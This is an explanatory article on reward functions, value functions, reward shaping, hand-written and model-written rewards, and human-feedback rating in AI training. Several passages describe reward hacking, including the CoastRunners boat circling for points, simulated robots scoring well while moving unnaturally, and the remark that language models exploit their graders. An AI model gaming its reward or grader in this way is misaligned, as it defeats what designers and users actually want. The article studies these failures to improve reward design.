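# Reward functions, value functions and learned reward models in AI training

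## What rewards, returns and value functions are

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number grading what it did, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make well-graded actions more likely. Researchers developed the method largely on games and on control problems such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. AI companies now use it to train large language models, the systems behind assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade behaviour after it happens, whereas learning by imitation needs examples of the right behaviour. This makes reinforcement learning especially useful when people can recognise a good result more easily than they can produce one.

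The *reward* is the number that scores a single step or a finished attempt. Someone chooses it, and that choice sets the goal of training. The *value function* gives how much reward will follow, on average, from a given situation if the program keeps acting as it does now. It is determined by the reward, the program's behavior and how its surroundings respond, rather than chosen directly, and in practice it has to be estimated.

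A *reward model* is a neural network that learns from people's judgements, usually comparisons between two outputs, to predict how good they would find a new output. It supplies the reward during training, but it is easily mistaken for a value function because it is learned from data and makes predictions. Its errors change the goal itself, unlike errors in a value estimate, which are wrong forecasts about a goal that is already set.

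### The parts of the problem

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process. An *agent*, here the program being trained, is in some *state*, a description of its situation, and takes an *action*. The *environment*, or the agent's surroundings, responds with a reward and a new state, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. "Markov" means that the state is assumed to contain everything that affects what happens next, so knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction. Training is meant to improve the agent's *policy*, written π, which is its rule for choosing actions. The probability that the agent takes action a in state s is π(a|s).

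Suppose a program has drafted an answer to a question; call this state A. It can submit the draft at once, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, or it can check the draft first. Checking earns a reward of −0.2 because it takes effort, and leads to state B, where the program has a checked answer. Submitting from B earns a reward of 2 and ends the attempt.

The reward at each step is a single number (whether one number can express every goal is a matter of dispute). What the agent should maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later ones usually counting for less:

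G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward for the action at time t. Some texts, including the lecture notes *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2026), label the same reward r_(t+1). The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Discounting also has a mathematical purpose. Without it, an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step forever would have an infinite return, and so would many worse agents. With γ below 1, the first agent's return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9, as the course notes *Policies and Value Function* show.

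With γ = 0.9, submitting from A brings a return of 1. Checking and then submitting brings −0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.6.

The choice of γ can determine which behaviour earns the higher return, though people tend to treat it as a technical setting. When γ is below 0.6, the return from checking, −0.2 + 2γ, is less than 1, so the program does better to hand in its unchecked draft. Whoever sets γ therefore decides part of the goal, namely how much a delay matters.

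### Value, action value and advantage

The value of a state is the expected return for an agent that starts there and follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s]

E stands for the average over the uncertainty in both the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action.

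In the example, V(B) is 2, because submitting is the only action in B. The action values in A are 1 for submitting and 1.6 for checking. Checking therefore has the higher value despite its lower immediate reward (−0.2 against 1), and a learner that ranked actions by immediate reward would never choose it.

If a policy submits half the time and checks half the time, the value of A is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.3. This is an average, since each attempt earns either 1 or 1.6. The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, so it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. Checking has an advantage of 1.6 − 1.3 = +0.3, and submitting has an advantage of 1 − 1.3 = −0.3. Many training procedures make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

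Because the advantage is relative to the policy's own average, the advantage of the better action shrinks as the policy improves. Suppose the program has learned to check nine times in ten. The value of A is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.54, so the advantage of checking has dropped from 0.3 to 0.06, and the advantage of submitting is now −0.54. Once the program always checks, the advantage of checking is zero. Checking still has a value of 1.6, but there is nothing left to gain by doing it more often.

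### The Bellman equation

Every term of the return after the first carries at least one factor of γ, so the return from now is the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step: G_t = r_t + γG_(t+1). Taking the average of both sides gives the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = E[r_t + γG_(t+1) | s_t = s] = E[r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) | s_t = s]

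The last step replaces the future return with its average from the next state, and that average is by definition the next state's value. If P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the same equation written out in full is

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ]

For state A and the half-and-half policy, this is the sum that gave 1.3.

A second version describes the best possible behaviour. Instead of averaging over what the policy does, it takes the best action in each state:

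V∗(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) V∗(s′) ]

In the example, V∗(A) is 1.6, the larger of 1 and 1.6. For problems of this kind, with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, some policy is at least as good as every other policy in every state. If two actions tie, there may be several such policies, but they all have the same value function, V∗.

The recursion matters little in an example this short, but it matters more when paths loop. Suppose checking is inconclusive half the time, returning the program to A with the same draft, and otherwise leads to B. The value of A now depends on itself. If checking is the best action, V∗(A) = −0.2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × V∗(A)), and solving for V∗(A) gives about 1.27, which is more than the 1 from submitting at once. Another way to find this value is to start with a guess of zero for both states, put the guesses into the right-hand side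 of the recursive equation, use the results as the new guesses, and repeat. The successive values for A are 1, 1.15, 1.22 and 1.25, approaching 1.27. *Value Functions*, lecture notes from MIT, proves that each pass leaves at most γ times the previous worst error. Any starting guess therefore leads to the same values, which also shows that the equation has only one solution.

The Bellman equation only makes values consistent with the reward, the discount factor, the policy and the behaviour of the surroundings. It doesn't determine what is worth doing. If every reward is zero, every value is zero. Conversely, any numbers can be the correct values for some reward. Take V(A) = −7 and V(B) = 40, picked at random, in the original example with the half-and-half policy. A reward of 40 for submitting from B and −25 for each of the two actions in A makes these values correct: 0.5 × (−25) + 0.5 × (−25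 + 0.9 × 40) = −7. Values that satisfy the equation therefore agree with some reward, but this doesn't establish whether anybody should have wanted that reward.

### When the goal changes and when it does not

In the original example, suppose the value of checking in A has fallen from 1.6 to 0.7. At least three events could have caused the drop.

| What changed | Value of checking in A | Value of A, half-and-half policy | Best achievable value of A |
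|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| The reward for a checked answer falls from 2 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 |
| The checking tool crashes half the time and the attempt ends there | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 |
| In B, the policy gives up half the time, for a reward of 0 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.6 |

(The last row assumes that giving up in B was always possible and that the policy had never done it before.)

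Only the lower reward changes the goal. The designer has decided that a checked answer is worth less, so a program that stops checking is doing what the designer asked. With the crashing tool, the designer still wants the same thing, but submitting at once has become the better action, and repairing the tool would reverse that. With the policy that gives up, neither the goal nor the environment has changed. Checking is a poor move because the program then throws the checked answer away half the time. The remedy is more training in state B, since 1.6 is still achievable.

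The value of checking is 0.7 in each case, so someone looking only at value estimates could not tell which of these had happened. Comparing returns across different rewards can also mislead. If a designer doubles every reward in the example, every value doubles too, but the program behaves no better.

### A language model as the agent

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes this as a decision process. The state is the prompt together with the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Adding the chosen token to the end of the text gives the new state. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the model emits a special end marker and the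 whole answer receives its grade.

Rewards that arrive only at the end are an old problem because they don't show which actions earned them. A chess program learns whether it won when the game is over, and the decisive move may have come thirty moves earlier. But a single final grade makes the definitions simple for language models. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating state values, sets γ = 1, as work on language models often does. The return from any point in an answer is then the final grade, and the value of a half-written answer is the average grade it would get if the model finished it many times.

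For any token but the last, the immediate reward is zero and the next state is certain, so the token's advantage is the value of the text after it minus the value of the text before it. Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly in half its attempts, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The prompt then has a value of 0.5. If the model writes an opening line from which 90% of continuations end correctly, the value rises to 0.9. The tokens in that line have a combined advantage of +0.4, even though each has a reward of zero. If the model then gets the answer wrong, the remaining tokens have a combined advantage of −0.9. The advantages over the whole answer add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt.

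Discounting guarantees that returns stay finite. Without it, a limit on length keeps them finite instead. Han and Hu assume that every answer eventually ends, which developers enforce by capping the number of tokens.

A coarser description of the same training treats the complete answer as a single action. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents this as the usual set-up. An attempt then consists of one prompt and one answer, with no intermediate states, and the value function reduces to one number per prompt, the average grade the model's answers to it receive. With a single grade at the end and no discounting, both descriptions have the same objective, but only the token-by-token version lets us ask which part of an answer earned the grade.

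*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the token-by-token version is unusual because adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so all the randomness lies in the policy. This holds when a model answers a question without tools, but not when it uses them. If the "check" in the earlier example means running a test on a piece of code, the test's output enters the state as text that the model did not write and could not fully predict. The next state then also depends on how the environment behaves, as it does for a robot.

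A language model has too many possible states for anyone to solve the Bellman equation state by state. The larger models in K2-Horizon, a recent open family, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so a single prompt has about 63 billion possible two-token continuations. Developers either train a second network, called a *critic*, to estimate the values, or use methods that don't need a critic.

### Where this comes in a model's training

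Reinforcement learning usually starts with a model that has already been trained in other ways. The first stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This stage takes most of the computing power. Developers at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi used 15.1 trillion tokens to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model, and then about 1.9 trillion more of carefully chosen material (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). The next stage is imitation, or *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to predict the tokens in demonstrations of good answers, which teaches it to respond to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely.

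Published recipes depart freely from this order. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the early template, stayed close to it. By Lambert's account, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for imitation, then trained a reward model on people's comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for step-by-step reasoning, was trained first by imitation, then by a long run of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then by imitation again on about 800,000 samples, many of them the model's own filtered output, and then by more reinforcement learning. Training for the flagship of *K2-Horizon* ended with imitation. Its developers trained five copies by reinforcement learning, each in a different field such as search or scientific reasoning, merged them into one model, and used demonstrations to fix the remaining weaknesses. Closed developers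 publish much less. In its document on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that post-training followed pretraining and that paid workers help improve its models by choosing between outputs, but it doesn't give the order or the amounts.

Reinforcement learning needs a source of reward. In chess, the rules provide it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes text generation as a decision process without a reward function. The actions are tokens from the vocabulary, each transition appends the chosen token to the text, and the starting states are prompts, but nothing in this setup ranks one finished answer above another. Lambert contrasts standard reinforcement learning, where the reward is a fixed part of the environment outside the designer's control, with language model training, where the designer has to build it. This gives the designer much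 more control over the result, but it also adds considerable work.

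## Writing a reward function by hand

Before writing a reward function, a designer has to know whether the goal can be expressed as a reward. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that whatever we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Most work in the field assumes this *reward hypothesis*. It is worded too loosely to prove or refute, so later researchers have asked what conditions a goal must meet for it to hold.

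### Which goals fit a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories, where a history records everything the agent observed and did. The preferences also rank gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. They look for a *Markov* reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step, which together with a discount ranks policies exactly as the preferences do. Such a reward exists if and only if the preferences obey five axioms:

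- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them. "I can't compare these" is not an option.
- *Transitivity*: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
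- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

The axioms from completeness to continuity come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues added temporal γ-indifference. Without this axiom, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history, which makes it much harder to compute and learn from. Bowling and colleagues have also published the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

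Some ordinary goals violate the axioms. Suppose a company wants a program to answer as many questions as possible while averaging no more than 10 errors a day. A careful policy answers 60 questions a day with no errors, and a reckless one answers 100 with 15 errors. The company prefers the careful policy because the reckless one exceeds the limit. Now suppose the program flips a coin each day to choose between one of these policies and a slow policy that answers 50 questions with no errors. The careful mixture averages 55 answers and no errors, and the reckless mixture averages 75 answers and 7.5 errors. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers the reckless mixture, which violates the independence axiom. A fixed penalty per error can't reproduce these preferences, because it would have to be more than 2.67 answers for the careful policy to score higher than the reckless one,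 but less than 2.67 for the reckless mixture to score higher than the careful mixture.

Completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared, is also open to dispute. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some philosophers hold happiness and justice to be incomparable. A designer who writes a single reward covering both has rejected that view, perhaps without noticing.

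*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some sets of policies a designer might consider acceptable, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies the best. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position.

Suppose a program writes two words in turn, each in British or American spelling, and the designer wants the spellings to match. If the state holds only which word comes next, the reward assigns a fixed number to each spelling of each word, b₁ (British) or a₁ (American) for the first and b₂ or a₂ for the second. The two consistent policies earn b₁ + b₂ and a₁ + a₂, and the two inconsistent ones earn b₁ + a₂ and a₁ + b₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so no choice of numbers can make both consistent policies beat both inconsistent ones.

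The remedy is to include the first spelling in the state and give a reward of 1 when the second word matches it. A language model's state already contains everything written so far, so it doesn't have this problem. Bowling and colleagues attribute such cases to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. They find the same violation in a goal that penalises variation in the total reward, where the best current choice depends on how lucky the agent has been so far. Adding information to the state fixes that case too, but not the error limit.

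Tasks that no reward function can express are not rare. Abel, Dabney and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested in small environments, and in nearly every setting some sets had no matching reward function. They also give a fast procedure that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, which few designers have. They also prove that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them.

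### One number or several

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that intelligence, including abilities such as perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their example is an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well in a world as complex as ours, it might have to recognise pebbles, learn how tides move them, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. They think a single reward can also handle goals with several parts, because one number can represent a weighted combination and a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases.

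Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a single number might suffice for some abilities, including learning and imitation. They mainly object to combining objectives in a weighted sum. For example, three policies for a delivery robot might score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on safety and speed. Someone might well want the balanced policy, but no weighting selects it, because with any weights that add up to 1, it scores 4 and one of the lopsided policies scores at least 5.

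That is a good argument against weighted sums but a weaker one against single-number rewards. A designer who grades a finished delivery can set the reward to the lower of the two scores, which gives 4 to the balanced policy and 0 to the others. Strict priorities are harder to express as a single number. If the designer wants safety first, with speed only breaking ties, those preferences violate continuity, because under any finite weight a large enough gain in speed outweighs a small enough chance of harm. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, in theory, a reward made of several numbers can be designed to pick out any given set of deterministic policies, which would include the consistent spellers.

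Vamplew and colleagues also argue that using several numbers is more general than using one, because a method built for several can also handle one, but not the reverse. An agent that learns about safety and speed separately can adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change, and after an accident its owner can see which trade-off it made. They add that the pebble collector resembles a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips consumes everything to do it.

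The two papers partly address different questions, as one is about what could produce intelligence and the other is largely about what is wise to build. The second question matters more to someone writing a reward. Even when the scores are separate, somebody must decide how to trade them off, because the agent has to act. Keeping them separate makes that decision visible, so someone can revise it.

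### Sparse rewards and hints

A reward that captures the goal may still be nearly useless for training. The lecture on reward in *Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) uses the example of chess, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. This reward is *sparse*, and a beginner that loses every game gets the same score each time and has nothing to learn from. One fix, called *reward shaping*, is to add smaller rewards during the game, such as +0.1 for capturing a pawn and +0.5 for capturing the queen. The reward then both defines the task and guides the learner towards it, and these purposes can conflict, since a program might learn to capture pawns even when doing so loses the game.

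Klassen's 2016 lecture on the standard remedy, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an early case of this problem. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

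The example from the previous section can go wrong in the same way. In state A, the program has a draft. Submitting it gives a reward of 1, while checking it gives a reward of −0.2 and leads to state B, where submitting gives a reward of 2. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Now add a move from B back to A with a reward of 0, perhaps because the program can discard the checked answer and start over. This move by itself doesn't change the best policy from A, which is to check once and then submit, for a return of 1.6.

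Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each check so that the program discovers checking sooner. A check now earns 0.8, and checking once and then submitting is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6. But the program can also keep checking and going back without ever submitting. That earns 0.8 on every second step, for a return of 0.8/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.2, so the bonus has made endless checking the best policy.

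Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a safe form of hint in 1999. The designer gives each state a *potential* Φ(s), a rough measure of how promising it is, and adds to every step from s to s′ the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Progress earns a bonus and going back incurs a penalty. Let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1, with a potential of 0 once the attempt has ended. Checking moves from A to B, which adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Moving back to A adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so each loop is still worth its original −0.2.

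| Behaviour starting in A | Original return | With a bonus of 1 per check | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Check once, then submit | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Check and go back, forever | −1.05 | 4.21 | −1.05 |

The cancellation is general. Over a whole attempt the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence the state it starts from. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and their order stays the same. Klassen derives this from the Bellman equation by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, which gives

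Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

for the new action values. Because Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the best action in each state is the same as before, and so are all the advantages. Nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too. The theorem also has a converse: a bonus on steps that doesn't have this form will change the best policy in some environment.

The potential has to be zero wherever an attempt ends, a condition that is easy to overlook. If a time limit can end an attempt in B and the designer leaves Φ(B) at 1, the program gains by being in B when time runs out, whether or not it ever submits.

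The hints help, even though they cancel out, because they arrive earlier. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which here is V∗(A) = 1.6 and V∗(B) = 2. With this potential, checking from A earns −0.2 + 0.9 × 2 − 1.6 = 0, submitting from A earns 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, submitting from B earns 2 − 2 = 0, and going back from B earns 0.9 × 1.6 − 2 = −0.56. The right action in each state now has the highest immediate reward, so the program no longer has to look ahead. Nobody knows V∗ in advance, but a rough guess is often available. For a grid where each move succeeds 80% of the time and each step has a reward of −1, Ng, Harada and Russell used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

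So a potential is a forecast of value that the designer has put into the reward. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ as its estimate of the action values. A bad forecast can slow learning, but unlike the flat bonus for checking, it can't change the goal.

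Many developers cap the hint instead. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training language models to search for information. The reward is the answer's F1 score, which measures its overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1, plus up to 0.25 for finding useful documents. A fully correct answer therefore always outranks a wholly wrong one. The bonus also gives the model something to learn from when all its attempts at a question have the same F1. But the cap is a weaker safeguard than a potential. An attempt with an F1 of 0.6 and perfect retrieval scores 0.85, ahead of an attempt with an F1 of 0.8 that found nothing useful.

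### The boat race

In the best-known failure of a hand-written reward, researchers used a game's existing score as the reward instead of writing their own. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand the aim as finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim.

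The agent found a lagoon away from the course where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. The targets work well enough as an extra incentive for people, who already want to win the race, but the agent was rewarded only for hitting targets.

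DeepMind (2020) later explained the case as a failure of shaping, in which the points for targets served as a hint but changed the best policy. In the theorem's terms, the boat gained points from the targets on every lap of the lagoon and never lost them. A reward for finishing, with a potential based on progress along the course, would have given the circling boat no net reward. But to write that reward, the designers would have had to notice that scoring well was different from racing well, and they noticed only after watching the trained agent. Most of the remedies OpenAI proposed add other evidence of what people want, such as demonstrations, human ratings of whole attempts, and training on many similar games so that the agent learns that the goal of a race is to finish. Language models exploit their graders in similar ways, which developers call reward hacking.

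### How experts do it

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how people trained in reinforcement learning design a reward function when they are trying to get it right. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then recruited 30 people from four American research universities, mostly doctoral students, and gave each an hour with a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty.

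Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another, with walls between some squares. On each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. They were paid $40, plus $10 if their agent was among the ten best.

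The researchers called a reward valid if the best policy under it achieved the highest possible true score. Of the submitted rewards, 83% were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners, where the agent has to walk furthest. The rewards had to work for any placement, so more than half the participants failed, although the task involved only four numbers.

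Most of the explicit errors came from ranking states by how good each one was and assigning numbers to match, which 83% of the participants did while thinking aloud. One of them, who knew the theory, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1.0), that being both was worst (−1.0), and that quenching thirst mattered more than eating. So a hungry agent with no thirst got 0.3 per step, and a fed but thirsty one got −0.35. The ranking is sensible, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so its best policy, like the endless checker's, is to repeat one action forever. It stays at the water and drinks, collecting 0.3 a step. Only about 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

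Participants also tuned their rewards to whichever algorithm they were using. Among the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly" was low, at about four extra well-fed steps in an attempt of 200, but some gaps were far larger. One participant dropped a reward that would have given about 28 well-fed steps per attempt with one algorithm, for another that gave almost none. 97% of participants added hints, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score.

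Other experiments suggest that this sensitivity is general. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true score. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07 where 1 would mean the same order. Good results with a reward in one set-up are therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

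The study covers one toy world with a true score to check against. Most real tasks lack such a score, which probably makes errors harder to catch. To handle such errors, *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and has the agent act cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover. The drop from 83% to 47% between layouts is what one would expect if people write rewards with only certain situations in mind.

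### Letting a language model write the reward

Designers now leave much of the trial and error to language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes the usual loop for simulated robots. A language model reads the task description, and often the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the best reward function based on the results. In one round, for a robot arm that had to press a button, success rates ranged from 0% to 89% across eight reward functions.

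Such searches often beat human-written rewards on benchmark scores. The researchers compared six published methods and tested 30 individual design choices. Only four clearly helped, and all four were simple, such as keeping the best version of the policy from a training run. But many of these searches keep whatever scores best on the benchmark, and people also wrote that score by hand. On simulated humanoids learning to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark score. Two of the researchers watched the recordings and judged all nine unnatural. To check that the score was at fault, they scripted two policies, one hopping while facing backwards and one rocking in place, which scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the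 weight of 300 kilograms.

There were only two raters, both of them authors, and on other tasks they often disagreed about what counts as natural. They rarely disagreed about the humanoids, giving the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings, each time with high confidence. They could see at once that the robots weren't walking properly, but the people who wrote the score had not managed to put that into a formula.

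## Collecting judgements from human evaluators

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of a program's behaviour, and developers build the reward from those judgements instead of writing a formula by hand.

### Why comparisons

Researchers had been training agents on human feedback since at least 2009, mostly on small problems. On larger problems, an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to grade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by asking people about less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and training a reward model to predict their judgements of the rest. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. Each answer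 took three to five seconds on average.

In the best-known result, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. It isn't clear how to write a reward for backflips by hand. But the researchers made those comparisons themselves, so the result shows only that designers can pass on a goal they already have in mind. Hired contractors did most of the judging on eight standard robot tasks, where 700 comparisons trained agents nearly as well as the tasks' own scores did. The Atari results were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human judgements, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

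The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to be consistent that way. A rater giving scores has to keep to one scale, so that a 6 in the morning means the same as a 6 in the afternoon, and different raters have to share that scale. A comparison needs no scale, but it carries less information because it doesn't show how much better the winner was. That may not matter much. On the robot tasks, the reward model learned much better from comparisons than from exact scores, probably because the scores varied widely in size. On the Atari games, neither was reliably better.

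The researchers also had to keep collecting judgements during training. When they collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its rallies became extremely long.

### Setting up the task

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The test partly measured how often applicants agreed with OpenAI's own researchers, and according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), those who agreed less than 75% of the time would usually fail. Screening for agreement makes sense if raters are there to apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. But a developer might instead want raters to provide evidence, such as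 doctors who know whether medical advice is sound, or to have the authority to decide, such as a sample of the public. If raters have that authority, their disagreement with the designers is part of what the developer wants to find out, rather than an error as it would be in the first role.

Users can also judge answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people type in a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one. These users know what they wanted, whereas a hired rater has to guess, but nobody screens or trains the users.

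InstructGPT's raters saw a prompt, usually from a customer trying an earlier model, and four to nine answers to it. The journalist Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI still has contractors review ChatGPT users' prompts, some of which contain sensitive personal information. Time limits affect what raters can check. In a survey of American data workers by the union CWA, more than half of those given a time estimate for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

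OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to work out what the user wanted, skip prompts that were too unclear, and consider truthfulness and possible harm. These aims conflict when a user asks for something harmful. Raters were told to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same person could prefer one answer for training and the other for testing. Instructions set part of the goal, just as the numbers in a hand-written reward do. The effect was benign in an earlier experiment by Christiano and colleagues, who told contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright. The robot learned better from those judgements than from comparisons based on the task's true score.

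Raters ranked the answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. Ranking nine answers is much faster than making 36 separate judgements, but the comparisons are less independent, because a rater who misreads one answer can get eight of them wrong. Raters also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer invented facts. OpenAI dropped a question about whether an output was potentially harmful, because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the output.

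The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. A developer can respond to disagreement by taking a majority vote, keeping every vote, removing unreliable raters or having raters discuss their answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons when they worked alone and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of that increase may come from one person persuading another rather than from both seeing the right answer.

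### What 73% agreement implies

Suppose each comparison has a right answer, each rater finds it with probability p, and raters make their mistakes independently and equally often in either direction. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p ≈ 0.84. A majority of three is right if all three raters are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93

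So on these assumptions, adding two raters cuts the error rate from 16% to 7%. (The first equation has another solution, p ≈ 0.16. Raters who were wrong 84% of the time would agree just as often.)

The summarisation project allows a rough check. Its raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. The researchers make mistakes too, which helps explain why this is far below 93%. If they were as accurate as the raters and everyone's errors were independent, voting should raise agreement to about 78%, close to the actual result. If the disagreements had all come from pairs with no right answer, voting would not have raised agreement at all. The check can't detect mistakes that raters and researchers share.

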